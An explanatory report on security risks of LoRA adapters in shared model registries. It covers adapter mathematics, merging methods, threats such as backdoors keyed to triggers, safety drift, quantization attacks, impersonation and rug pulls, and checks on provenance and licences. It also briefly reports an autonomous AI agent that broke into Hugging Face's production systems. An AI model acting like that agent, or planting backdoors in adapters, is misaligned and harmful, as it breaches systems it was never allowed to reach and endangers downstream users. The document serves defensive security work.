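# Supply-chain risk in shared adapter registries for machine-learning models, from hub publication to deployment

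## What an adapter is and who handles it before it reaches users

An adapter is a small file of trained numbers that changes the behavior of a large machine-learning model, called the base model. The base model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Software loads the adapter alongside them, and the two together produce the output. Developers make adapters to give a model a new task or language, and many publish them on hubs, public sites where anyone can upload or download models and adapters. Companies often copy the models and adapters they want into an internal registry, their own store of those approved for use.

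Supply-chain risk comes from using parts made by strangers. A part may be faulty, accidentally or deliberately, and the people who deploy it did not see it made. Ordinary software has the same problem, but adapters add a further difficulty because people combine them. A reviewer typically checks one adapter at a time, while the user runs two or three at once on top of a base model.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group hires a software company to build a tool that writes short German summaries of clinicians' notes. The company, the integrator, picks an open base model, downloads a note-summarising adapter from a hub and licenses a German-language adapter from a vendor. Both adapters fit the base model, and both may have passed every check anyone ran on them. But their makers have never heard of each other, and nobody has run the three parts together before the integrator does.

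### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each step the model takes a list of numbers x that represents the text so far, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes the result on. Training sets the entries of W, which are called weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little more, on a smaller set of examples, to make it better at a particular job. In full fine-tuning any weight may change, so the result is a second model as large as the first. According to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), one copy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, and a hundred fine-tuned copies would take up about 35 terabytes.

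Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves W alone and trains a correction to it. They guessed that the change a new task requires is far simpler than the matrix it applies to, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small, often 16 or less. The adapted matrix is

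W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that the adapter's author chooses and that turns the correction up or down. Training starts with B at zero, so a new adapter does nothing at first and acquires its effect gradually.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. A model with 32 layers and two such matrices adapted in each layer would need 64 of these pairs, or about 8.4 million numbers. At two bytes per number, the file is about 17 megabytes. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the adapter to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix. A hundred such adapters and one shared base model take up about 354 gigabytes.

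A small adapter file can still have a large effect. The product BA is a full-sized matrix, and adding it can alter all 16.8 million entries of W. The rank limits how many independent patterns in the input the correction can respond to (here, 16 per matrix), but that is enough for many tasks. On RoBERTa, an older language model, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights and reached an average of 87.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The published average for fine-tuning all 125 million weights was 86.4. Anyone who adds an adapter to a product should therefore treat the decision almost like adding a new model.

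### What an adapter package contains

People speak of an adapter as one file, but a hub distributes a folder. The usual format comes from PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning), a software library for making and loading adapters. Its maker is Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest hub. One example in the *PEFT documentation* is an adapter for a model with 350 million weights; it consists of two files, and the larger is 6.3 megabytes. Other firms have adopted the layout. Thinking Machines' *lora adapter* tutorial, for instance, shows customers of its training service how to convert their adapters to the same two files. A fuller package has four kinds of content:

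- The weights file holds A and B for every matrix that the author adapted. It can hold more than that, including whole layers that the author retrained and entries for newly added words.
- The configuration file records the rank, α, the list of matrices to adapt and the name of the base model. It has a field for the base model's revision, meaning its exact version.
- Tokenizer and template files are optional. A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, or tokens. A template sets out instructions and user messages in the layout that the model expects. If the author added tokens, the adapter needs the matching tokenizer.
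- The model card is a description for human readers. Software can load the adapter without it, as Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* points out.

An adapter's configuration file affects behaviour as directly as its weights do. Hugging Face's *LoRA* reference page describes a setting that scales the correction by α/√r instead of α/r. With α and r both at 16, the first formula multiplies BA by 4 and the second by 1. Changing one word in the configuration therefore makes the correction four times as strong without changing the weights file.

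Several other settings on that page would surprise a reviewer who knew only the basic formula. Authors can train the base model's bias terms (constants added after a multiplication) along with the adapter, and Hugging Face warns that disabling such an adapter does not restore the base model's original output. A variant called activated LoRA saves computation by applying the adapter only from a chosen sequence of tokens onward, so a tester whose prompts omit that sequence tests only the base model. Some training methods alter the base weights before training begins, so the adapter does not fit an ordinary copy of the base model unless its author converts it first.

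The fields for the base model's name and revision are both optional. A name without a revision refers to whatever version the hub currently serves. Such omissions are common on hubs.

### Four ways to use several adapters

The simplest way to use two adapters is to keep both in memory and activate one at a time. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, developers can load, switch and delete adapters on a standard model without extra wrapping. The choice of adapter can differ for each request, even among requests that the model processes together. In Hugging Face's example, a batch of nine sentences includes three English ones for the base model, three French ones for a French adapter and three German ones for a German adapter. An engineer can also replace an adapter in a running model with another that takes over its name, which the *PEFT documentation* calls hotswapping.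 Because each request uses at most one adapter, tests on single adapters come close to what users get, but only if the operator knows which adapter was active. The name does not reliably identify it, because hotswapping can put a different adapter under the same name.

Taking turns would suit the hospital badly. It wants a summary in German from one pass through the model, so it needs both adapters at work together. The second way, adding, does this by applying both corrections to the same matrix:

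W′ = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights the integrator picks to set how much each adapter counts (each adapter's α/r is omitted for brevity). Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* gives a small example of why merging is appealing. An adapter for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, answered in Hinglish when asked about sadness but gave little useful advice. A mental-health adapter gave better advice but in the wrong language, and a merged adapter gave concrete advice in Hinglish. The example covers only one question, so it is little more than evidence that combining adapters can work.

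The third way is to merge the adapter into the base model, which means the software computes W′ once and stores it in place of W. Merging removes the delay of handling the base model and adapter separately. The PEFT library has one function that merges but keeps a copy of the adapter, so an engineer can undo the step, and another that discards the adapter and returns a standalone model. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers the original matrix, but that requires having BA. If the integrator delivers only the merged model, the hospital receives one set of weights with no visible sign of the merge, and it cannot remove the summarising adapter if someone later finds a fault in it.

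The fourth way is routing, in which software chooses which adapters to apply at run time. A simple router reads each request and picks one adapter for it. PEFT also includes a router called Arrow, which chooses adapters for each token. Arrow finds the input direction to which each adapter responds most strongly. As the model runs, Arrow compares every token's internal representation with these directions, selects the closest adapters (three by default) and mixes their outputs in proportion to the match. The mixture can change from one token to the next, so there is no fixed set of combined weights to inspect. Hugging Face states that Arrow's router cannot be merged into the base model.

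### Adding the products or adding the factors

"Adding two adapters" can mean two different calculations, and tools do not always make clear which one they perform. The first calculation multiplies each pair of matrices and then adds the products, giving B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. The second adds the factors first and multiplies afterwards:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms are cross terms. Each joins half of one adapter to half of the other, and nobody trained either of them.

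A small example shows what the cross terms do. Suppose W is a 2×2 matrix and both adapters have rank 1. Adapter 1 has B₁ = (1, 0) and A₁ = (1, 0), so it adds the first input to the first output. Adapter 2 has B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (0, 1), so it adds the second input to the second output. If the integrator adds the products, each input feeds its own output, as the adapters' authors intended. If the integrator adds the factors, B and A both become (1, 1), and their product has a 1 in all four cells. The first input now also feeds the second output, and the second input also feeds the first output, though neither adapter contained those connections. Weighting the adapters differently changes the size of the cross terms but removes them only when one of the weights is zero.

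In the same example, reversing the sign of every number in B₁ and A₁ leaves their product unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Adapter 1 on its own behaves exactly as before, so no test of its behaviour could distinguish the new file from the old one. But when the factors are added again, the two crossed cells hold −1 instead of 1. Tests on single adapters therefore cannot determine, even in principle, how a sum of factors will behave.

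PEFT offers both calculations through one function, which takes a list of adapters, their weights and the name of a method. Hugging Face explains in its post on merging what the methods combine:

| Method in PEFT | What it combines | Cross terms | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | the products, exactly | none | the rank of the result is the sum of the ranks |
| svd | the products, followed by an approximation of lower rank | none before the approximation | the result keeps the largest input rank unless the user sets another |
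| linear | the factors A and B, separately | yes | the adapters must have equal rank |
| ties, magnitude_prune, dare_linear, dare_ties | the factors, after deleting some entries | yes | the two dare methods delete entries at random |
| the same four names ending in _svd | the products, after deleting some entries, followed by the approximation | none before the approximation | random deletion again in the dare methods |

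The "cat" (concatenation) method places B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacks A₁ on top of A₂. Multiplying the two larger matrices gives exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, so the output is the same as if both original adapters were active. Hugging Face recommends trying this method first but warns that the merged adapter grows with each adapter added and may exhaust memory.

The function's default method is svd, named after singular value decomposition. Two adapters of rank 16 can add up to a correction of rank 32, but by default svd keeps only the 16 strongest directions. The directions it drops are the weakest, but not necessarily the least important. The method also does not run on weights in the common 16-bit formats. Perhaps for that reason, the worked example in Hugging Face's reference page loads its base model in 16 bits and merges two adapters with "linear", at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A developer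 who copies the example gets cross terms, which the example does not mention.

Ludwig, an open-source training tool, adds to the confusion. It passes its merges to the same PEFT function, but its *Multi-Adapter PEFT* page describes "linear" as a weighted sum of weight deltas. A delta is normally the product BA, so a reader would expect the result that "cat" gives. The page also says that Ludwig normalises the weights a user enters. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the manual of a separate library, is clearer because it distinguishes merging the factors from merging the products and gives the formulas for each. An integrator who records "linear merge, 0.7 and 0.3" must also record the tool, its version and, for the dare methods, the random seed, or nobody else can rebuild the model.

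Even if the adapters' products are added exactly, the combined model may not behave like its parts, because later layers respond to both corrections at once.

### The hands an adapter passes through

In the hospital case, the chain starts with the base developer, who trained the base model, added whatever safeguards it has and released it in one or more versions. The adapter author comes next, and for the summarising adapter this might be a university group or one person with a rented graphics card. The author chose the training examples, wrote the configuration file and may be the only person who ever saw the data. The author then uploaded the folder to the hub, which stores it and lets anyone download it.

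The integrator instead buys the German adapter from a vendor under a contract, perhaps with test results and a support address. The contract gives the integrator someone to call, but it does not show how the vendor made the adapter, which may have started from something on a hub.

Both adapters go to the integrator, who makes most of the choices that determine what users will see. These choices form the deployed configuration: the exact base version, the numerical precision, the adapters and their weights, the merging method, the prompt template and the serving software. Precision is included because integrators often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the weights slightly. The registry owner, here a platform team at the integrator, decides which files to admit to the internal registry and which to remove. The last party in the chain is the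 operator, the hospital group, which runs the product and answers to the clinicians who rely on it.

Parties further along this chain know less about how an adapter was trained. The developer of the summarising adapter knows its training data but doesn't know that it will be combined with a German adapter. The integrator is the first party able to test the combination, but also the first with a delivery deadline. The hospital sees every summary but knows almost nothing about the training.

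Real chains are often longer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It counted a model as the child of another if the model's page declared it a fine-tuned, quantized, merged or adapter version of that other model. The family of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 147 members across five generations. An adapter's "base model" may therefore be a modification of an already modified model, with each change made by a party the integrator has never dealt with.

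### The size and ownership of the main hub

Most of this traffic goes through Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, put the hub at more than 3 million models and 18 million users, including more than 200,000 companies. His figure for models does not separate adapters from complete models.

The best available count of adapters is older. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, collected the descriptions of 834,963 models on the hub and found that 50,465, about 6%, had both the PEFT label and an adapter configuration file. They retrieved 49,982 of the configuration files, and 48,007 of those adapters used LoRA. If the share has held, the hub now has roughly 180,000 such adapters. This rough guess is probably low for adapters of every kind, because the method leaves out those saved without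 a PEFT configuration file. The adapters they found cluster on a few families of base model, including 13,421 on Alibaba's Qwen, 6,679 on Meta's Llama and 5,661 on Google's Gemma. This clustering helps make combining adapters attractive, because an integrator who picks a popular base model will find many adapters for its family. However, each family contains many sizes and versions, and an adapter for one will often not fit another.

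Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy the hub, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia chips. The US Department of Justice has since asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. Huang said Nvidia's engineers could help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, among other things, but the announcement gave no detail on how the hub would check uploads.

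## Deciding which threats the checks must cover

The integrator in the hospital case can't leave the checking to the hub, which handles millions of uploads and has no information about the product. The integrator has to work out what could go wrong with its two adapters and who could detect it. There are six main possibilities, and a check that catches one is often useless against the others.

### Six ways an adapter can cause harm

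An adapter package can carry code. The weights should be plain numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions that run when the file is loaded, and a package may include scripts. MITRE's *AI Artifacts*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both routes. The target is the computer that loads the file, so the damage may occur before the model produces any output.

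The package may also come from someone other than its apparent author. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a widely used list of security risks, warns that an attacker can open an account that resembles a known supplier's or take over the real one. Even if the author is who they claim to be, the file may change later. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes attackers who publish a sound component, wait for people to adopt it and then push a harmful update, because reviewers look hardest at a component when they first consider it. If the hospital's software requests an adapter by name without fixing the revision, it could fetch such an update at the next restart. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

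A breach of the hub could have the same result even if the author is honest and careful. An intruder with write access to the hub's storage could replace an adapter without changing its name or the account it appears under.

Harmful behaviour can also hide in the weights. A model with a backdoor acts normally until it meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that a trigger can be a topic or a language as well as an odd word. Someone who tried the summarising adapter only on English notes could therefore miss a backdoor that responds to German. Even an adapter from a known author could have a backdoor, since a third party may have planted examples in the author's training data.

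Models can become unsafe without an attacker. Base developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and further training on harmless examples can weaken those refusals. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift and distinguish it from a backdoor, in which the bad behaviour depends on a trigger. Drift affects ordinary inputs, so testers have a fair chance of detecting it with a good set of safety questions. Those questions will miss a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger.

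Lastly, approved parts can interact badly. The German adapter and the summarising adapter might each keep a warning about a drug dose but drop it when used together. Quantization can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which a model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantizes it. Testing only the separate parts, or only the full-precision model, would miss these faults.

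| Threat | Check that addresses it | Who can perform it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the package | Scan every file for anything that can run; accept only weight formats that hold plain numbers | The hub at upload; the registry owner at admission | Real attacks |
| False identity, or a file swapped after review | Confirm the publisher through a second channel; fix the exact revision and compare hashes | The registry owner, with help from the author or vendor | Impersonation of real organisations on a live hub |
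| Breach of the hub | Compare each file with a hash or signature from outside the hub | The author, who signs; the registry owner, who compares | One breach in 2026, with no report of an altered model |
| Behaviour hidden in the weights | Scan the weights; probe the adapter's behaviour on its base model | The registry owner or a specialist tester | Laboratory work only |
| Safeguards weakened by accident | Ask the same safety questions with and without the adapter | The author, the vendor or the registry owner | Experiments with harmless training data |
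| Bad interaction between approved parts | Test the deployed configuration | The integrator; the operator before acceptance | Laboratory work |

Several of these threats can occur together. For example, an intruder at the hub might plant malware or a backdoor in a file. Checking the file's signature would catch the intruder's version, but not a backdoor already in the author's original.

### Why adapters attract less scrutiny than full models

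Adopting a new base model usually takes planning, because someone has to find storage and graphics cards for many gigabytes of weights, and a manager probably has to approve the cost. A 17-megabyte adapter downloads in seconds and runs on a base model that the team already has. An engineer can try it on five notes, like the summaries and keep it without feeling that anyone has made a decision. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), users of public hubs often deploy adapters after no more than a quick sanity check.

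Adapter authors are also harder to judge than base-model developers. Li and colleagues contrast base models from trusted sources with adapters, which people can download and use immediately without any institutional review. A large base-model developer has a reputation to lose and usually a security contact, while an adapter's author may be known only by a username. OWASP notes that a model card doesn't guarantee where a model came from.

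Adapters can also reach a product by routes that nobody monitors. Red Hat (2026), a software company, says that besides using the hub, people attach adapters to proposed code changes, pack them into container images (bundles of software ready to run) and share them through cloud storage. It also says that nobody virus-scans or signs these files the way they would ordinary programs. Red Hat sells a platform for running models, so it has a reason to put this strongly, but an internal registry can't review a file that never passes through it.

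Adapter files are small, but testing an adapter's behaviour requires running the whole model, so it takes about as much computing as testing a new base model. A team with one base model and forty adapters has forty such tests to run even before it combines any adapters. Teams that set the depth of a review by the size of the download will badly under-test adapters.

### What has happened and what researchers have only demonstrated

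In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Scripps News reported that OpenAI later acknowledged the system was its own.

Hugging Face said in July that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications, and that it had verified its own published software as clean. Its statement did not explain how it had checked the public models. In August, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reported that the only customer content the intruder reached was five datasets, apparently connected with security-testing challenges, and that the breach affected no customer-facing models. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*,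 the intruder entered the production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. An organisation that had recorded hashes of its adapters before 11 July could download the adapters again and compare hashes to check whether its own files had changed.

Nobody appears to have documented a backdoored adapter in public use. The published examples come from people who made the adapters to study them. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a paper on repairing adapters, compares one ordinary adapter with five backdoored ones, all on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Red Hat reproduced a proof of concept with a 35-megabyte adapter for a very small Qwen model. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the closest example to a real case is an experiment in which researchers took six publicly available adapters and added the harmful behaviour themselves.

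These experiments show that backdoored adapters are feasible, but they don't show how common they are. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because backdoors are designed to go unnoticed and few people look for them. A clinician who set one off by accident would see a single odd summary and probably take it for an ordinary model error. On the other hand, attackers have easier options. Malware in a package can give them control of a computer at once, whereas a backdoor is useful only if they can get the trigger into the product and gain something from the output. They would gain little from a tool that writes summaries for clinicians to read, but much more from an assistant that can send payments or run code, so the assistant's integrator has better reason to pay for backdoor screening.

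Some cases that security guides present as attacks were demonstrations. OWASP describes PoisonGPT, an altered model on Hugging Face that spread false information, as an actual attack. The article it cites is titled "How we hid a lobotomized LLM on Hugging Face", so the people who altered the model wrote it. They altered a complete model rather than an adapter. OWASP's stronger examples of real attacks involve ordinary software. Attackers got developers to download a compromised component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and OWASP reports that other attackers are believed to have exploited flaws in Ray, a system for managing AI computing, on many servers.

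Internal registries are also vulnerable. Researchers found container registries open to the internet that held more than 1,000 AI models, according to a MITRE case study reproduced on the website PromptRiskDB. About 70% of those registries also allowed outsiders to write to them. The case shows an exposure rather than an attack, but anyone who found a writable registry could have replaced a file that its owner had already approved.

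Accidental weakening may well be the most common of the six problems, although the evidence for it is less dramatic. It can happen when an author trains an adapter on a harmless dataset and doesn't test its safety. Li and colleagues confirmed in experiments that training on purely benign examples can compromise the safeguards of models trained to follow instructions.

### The state of defences

Researchers have proposed many defences, but integrators cannot use most of them. Li and colleagues group the defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a finished adapter can no longer prepare the base model or supervise the training, so they have to rely on screening and repair.

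Some screening methods read the adapter's weights, others need the model's probabilities for each next token, and a few use only the model's text output. Methods that need less access are easier to deploy, but they can generally detect and repair less. One detector with near-perfect results on its own test set caught none of the adapters from a later attack, so a good benchmark score does not guarantee that a detector will catch new attacks. Repair methods adjust or delete the weights that seem responsible for harmful answers. They depend on the defender's examples of harm, and according to the survey, the repair may fail or make things worse if the attacker had a different goal.

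Li and colleagues also tested attacks from one stage against defences from another, and the defences rarely worked. Whether a defence worked depended on the base model's design and the state of its existing safeguards, so one that succeeded on one model could fail on another. The attacks were also unreliable. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on older models but lost much of their effect on newer ones. Backdoors meant to spread from one language to another failed completely, although earlier work had reported almost perfect results on larger models.

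The models in these tests had 1 billion to 4 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the larger models in many products. But the results give integrators good reason to distrust any success rate, for an attack or a defence, measured on a base model other than the one they use.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify the risk

Security teams often build their checklists from two public sources. One is the top-ten list of risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The 2025 edition ranked supply chain third and named malicious LoRA adapters as a risk, both when developers merge them and when serving software loads them onto a running model. OWASP also warned that people can use merging to bypass reviews. It recommended vetting suppliers, testing each model in its intended use, keeping a signed inventory of components, and checking hashes and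 signatures.

One of OWASP's scenarios conflates two threats. In it, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and hides "vulnerabilities and malicious code" in an adapter, which opens a way into the system once someone merges it. But merging only adds the adapter's numbers to the model's, so any code would have to be in a script or an unsafe file format, and scanning the files would be the right check for it. Weights altered to distort the model's behaviour would pass that scan and need a separate test.

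OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August. Supply chain now ranks fourth, and its definition covers adapters as well as third-party models and training data, according to SC Media, which produced its article in partnership with OWASP. The change in rank is weak evidence about adapter risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a practitioner vote makes up three-quarters of each score, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases make up the rest. Supply chain fell because excessive agency, the risk of giving AI systems too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. A backdoored adapter also falls partly under the fifth entry, data and model poisoning, which now includes subverted fine-tuning.

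The other source is ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains. It classifies what attackers do, so one bad adapter may involve several entries:

- MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* (AML.T0010) is the general technique of getting into a system through its hardware, data, AI software or model.
- MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* (AML.T0058) covers the upload of a harmful model to a public registry.
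- The rug-pull entry (AML.T0109) fits a file that changes after review.
- The entry on AI artifacts (AML.T0112.001) fits code in the package.

MITRE ATLAS's entry for supply-chain compromise through models, *Model* (AML.T0010.003), describes an organisation that downloads a base model and fine-tunes it on private data. The definition leaves out adapters, where a stranger has done the fine-tuning. PromptRiskDB gives the entry the maturity label "realized", ATLAS's term for a technique that attackers have used in real incidents. The entry also covers conventional malware in model files, so the label is not evidence that attackers have used backdoored adapters.

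All these ATLAS entries, and the adapter scenarios in OWASP's 2025 edition, involve an adversary. A registry owner who copies them into a checklist will have to add lines for an honest author whose training weakened the model's refusals, and for two adapters that are sound separately but fail when combined.

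## Choosing an adapter and checking where it came from

Before scanning or testing an adapter, the integrator needs to know who published it, which base model it fits, what data its author used, what the licence allows and whether it contains other people's adapters. The integrator then has to make sure that the files it downloads are the ones it checked. This order makes sense because studying the licence is pointless if the publisher is an impostor.

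### Identifying the publisher

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Anyone can register an unclaimed account name, so a familiar name is weak evidence of who runs the account. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) told fellow members of Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, that he could not join the hub's "debian" account with his debian.org address. He concluded that the account had no link to the project's domain, and set up a temporary account for the project called DebianOrg.

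Checking the publisher's identity from outside the hub is safer. The integrator can find the university group's website and follow its link to the hub account, or write to the author at an address it already trusts. If the author is known only by a username, the integrator has nothing to compare it with and should record the publisher as unknown.

People also look at how popular a model is and how well its author has documented it. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Among the users, 37.5% rated documentation as critical to their choice, compared with 13.9% for download figures, 12.5% for a known organisation and 8.3% for likes.

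An impostor can fake popularity and copy documentation. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text, at openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). Someone then published Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with a nearly identical description and a link to OpenAI's genuine model card. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

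The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* that the fake repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. It considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two automatic-looking patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious script, several named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it.

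Anyone who had followed a link from OpenAI's own announcement would have reached the real account instead of the fake. The fake was presented as a complete model, but adapters are on the same hub and have the same download counters. A high download count is weak evidence that an adapter is good, and it doesn't show who published it. A low count isn't a warning sign either, since a good adapter for German clinical notes might have only forty users.

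### Confirming the base model and its version

To confirm that the adapter fits, the integrator should compare the base model's name and revision in the adapter's configuration file with those in the product, rather than rely on the hub page's description alone.

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found an adapter whose hub page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, although its configuration file listed Llama 3. When they merged four sound adapters into Llama 3.1, the model scored 61.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the Llama 3 adapter lowered the score to 38.1%. Some of that loss may be due to the adapter itself rather than the mismatch, because its correction was nearly three times as large as the largest of the other four, and none of the merges tested it on Llama 3.

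A quick trial would not have exposed the mismatch. Aharon and colleagues ran ten short prompts with and without each adapter and compared the model's predictions for the next token. The Llama 3 adapter changed the predictions by an amount well within the range for the sound adapters. The prompts did confirm that another adapter, advertised for writing code, had no effect because its correction was so close to zero. Software can detect a near-zero correction from the weights file without running the model.

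To see how common such problems are, the same researchers searched the hub for adapters for one Llama 3.1 model and one Mistral model, and drew 40 from each set of results. An adapter passed if its files loaded, its configuration listed the intended base and its correction was not negligible. Only 6 of the 80 passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base from the one the researchers had searched for, and many of those may work well on their own base, so the 92% failure rate is not a defect rate. The sample is better evidence that hub search is a poor guide to compatibility, particularly for Mistral, where none of the 40 passed.

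An integrator who compares names may also reject a good adapter, because copies of one base model circulate under several account names. Comparing hashes of the base model's files can show whether two copies are the same, and Aharon and colleagues published hashes for the two bases they used. But this helps only if the adapter's author recorded which copy they trained on. If the revision is missing, the integrator should ask the author. If that fails, the integrator can reasonably guess that it was the version the hub was serving when the author uploaded the adapter, and should record this as a guess.

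*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count of missing facts. It covers the hub's metadata, the labelled fields that developers fill in on a model card, for 1,922,385 models as of 8 August 2025. The metadata named a base model for 29.6% of them. This isn't a failure rate for adapters, because some models were trained from scratch and have no base to name, and an adapter's configuration file may list the base even if the card does not. Still, an integrator who relies on the card alone will often find no base model listed.

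### Reading the training data and the licence

Authors disclose their training data even less often. In the same audit, 136,890 models (7.1%) had a training dataset listed in their metadata. An earlier study that Jewitt and colleagues cite found a share of about 14%.

This gap is serious for the hospital because clinical notes contain patients' details, and a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training text. If the card for the summarising adapter names a dataset, the integrator should check the dataset's own page to see where the notes came from and who may use them. If the card doesn't name one and the author doesn't reply, another adapter is probably the better choice. For the German adapter, the integrator can ask for these facts in the contract.

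The licence sets the conditions for using the adapter and passing it on. Three common licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD 3-Clause, allow almost any use, but anyone who redistributes the work must include the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues checked whether these were present. They took models with at least one like and linked them to their named training datasets and to GitHub applications that load them, which gave 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In 28,724 of these chains, each part was labelled with one of the three licences, and the researchers used software to search those parts for the full licence text and a notice naming the rights holder.

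| Found in the files | Datasets (1,015) | Models (4,077) | Applications (16,408) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

The next check covered the few datasets and models that had both. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (27.59%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%). The first figure is rough because it rests on only 58 cases. The search also required the same wording, apart from punctuation and capitals, so a reworded credit would have counted as lost.

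Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without these texts may fall outside the licence, though they note that they are not lawyers. An integrator can at least ask the author for a missing text and save any existing licence and notices with the adapter.

The hospital also has to read the base model's licence, because it needs permission to use both the adapter and the base, and an Apache 2.0 label on the adapter covers only the adapter. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, examined 12,180 code repositories and the models and datasets they depend on. Across all three kinds of item, 35.4% had no declared licence, and 52% of the supply chains contained at least one conflict. They define conflicts broadly, including missing licences and some combinations of MIT with Apache 2.0. They reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 by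 the time the paper was written.

Software can guess some missing entries. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and reuse method (how a model was made from its parent, such as by fine-tuning or merging) were empty. They trained classifiers on the models' tags and the names of the settings in their configuration files. The classifiers predicted the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the task label 91.3% of the time. After the researchers filled in missing licences the same way, the share of incompatible licence patterns rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. Such guesses could help a registry owner decide which adapters to examine first, but they can't replace a licence, because only the rights holder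 can give permission.

### Tracing earlier adapters

The summarising adapter may derive from someone else's adapter or from a merge of three. To find out, the integrator follows the base-model entry from page to page until it reaches a base developer's own release. It checks each page for mentions of merging and repeats the earlier checks for every ancestor it finds. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey of publishers and users, under a third of each group said they traced a model beyond its immediate parent.

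An adapter's ancestry is often undocumented. According to *modelDNA* (2026), an earlier study found that more than 60% of models on the hub had no documented parentage. A merged adapter's weights file doesn't list the adapters it was made from either. Without a record, the integrator has to ask the author, choose another adapter or try to infer the ancestry.

### Inferring parentage from weights and outputs

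Most methods for inferring ancestry compare complete models. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) subtract the structure that training produces even in unrelated models, then check whether the remainders match. In tests on GPT-2 and some simpler networks, their score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, even if someone had merged a LoRA adapter into the descendant or quantized it. It also correctly sorted ten public LLaMA-2 models into three relatives and seven non-relatives.

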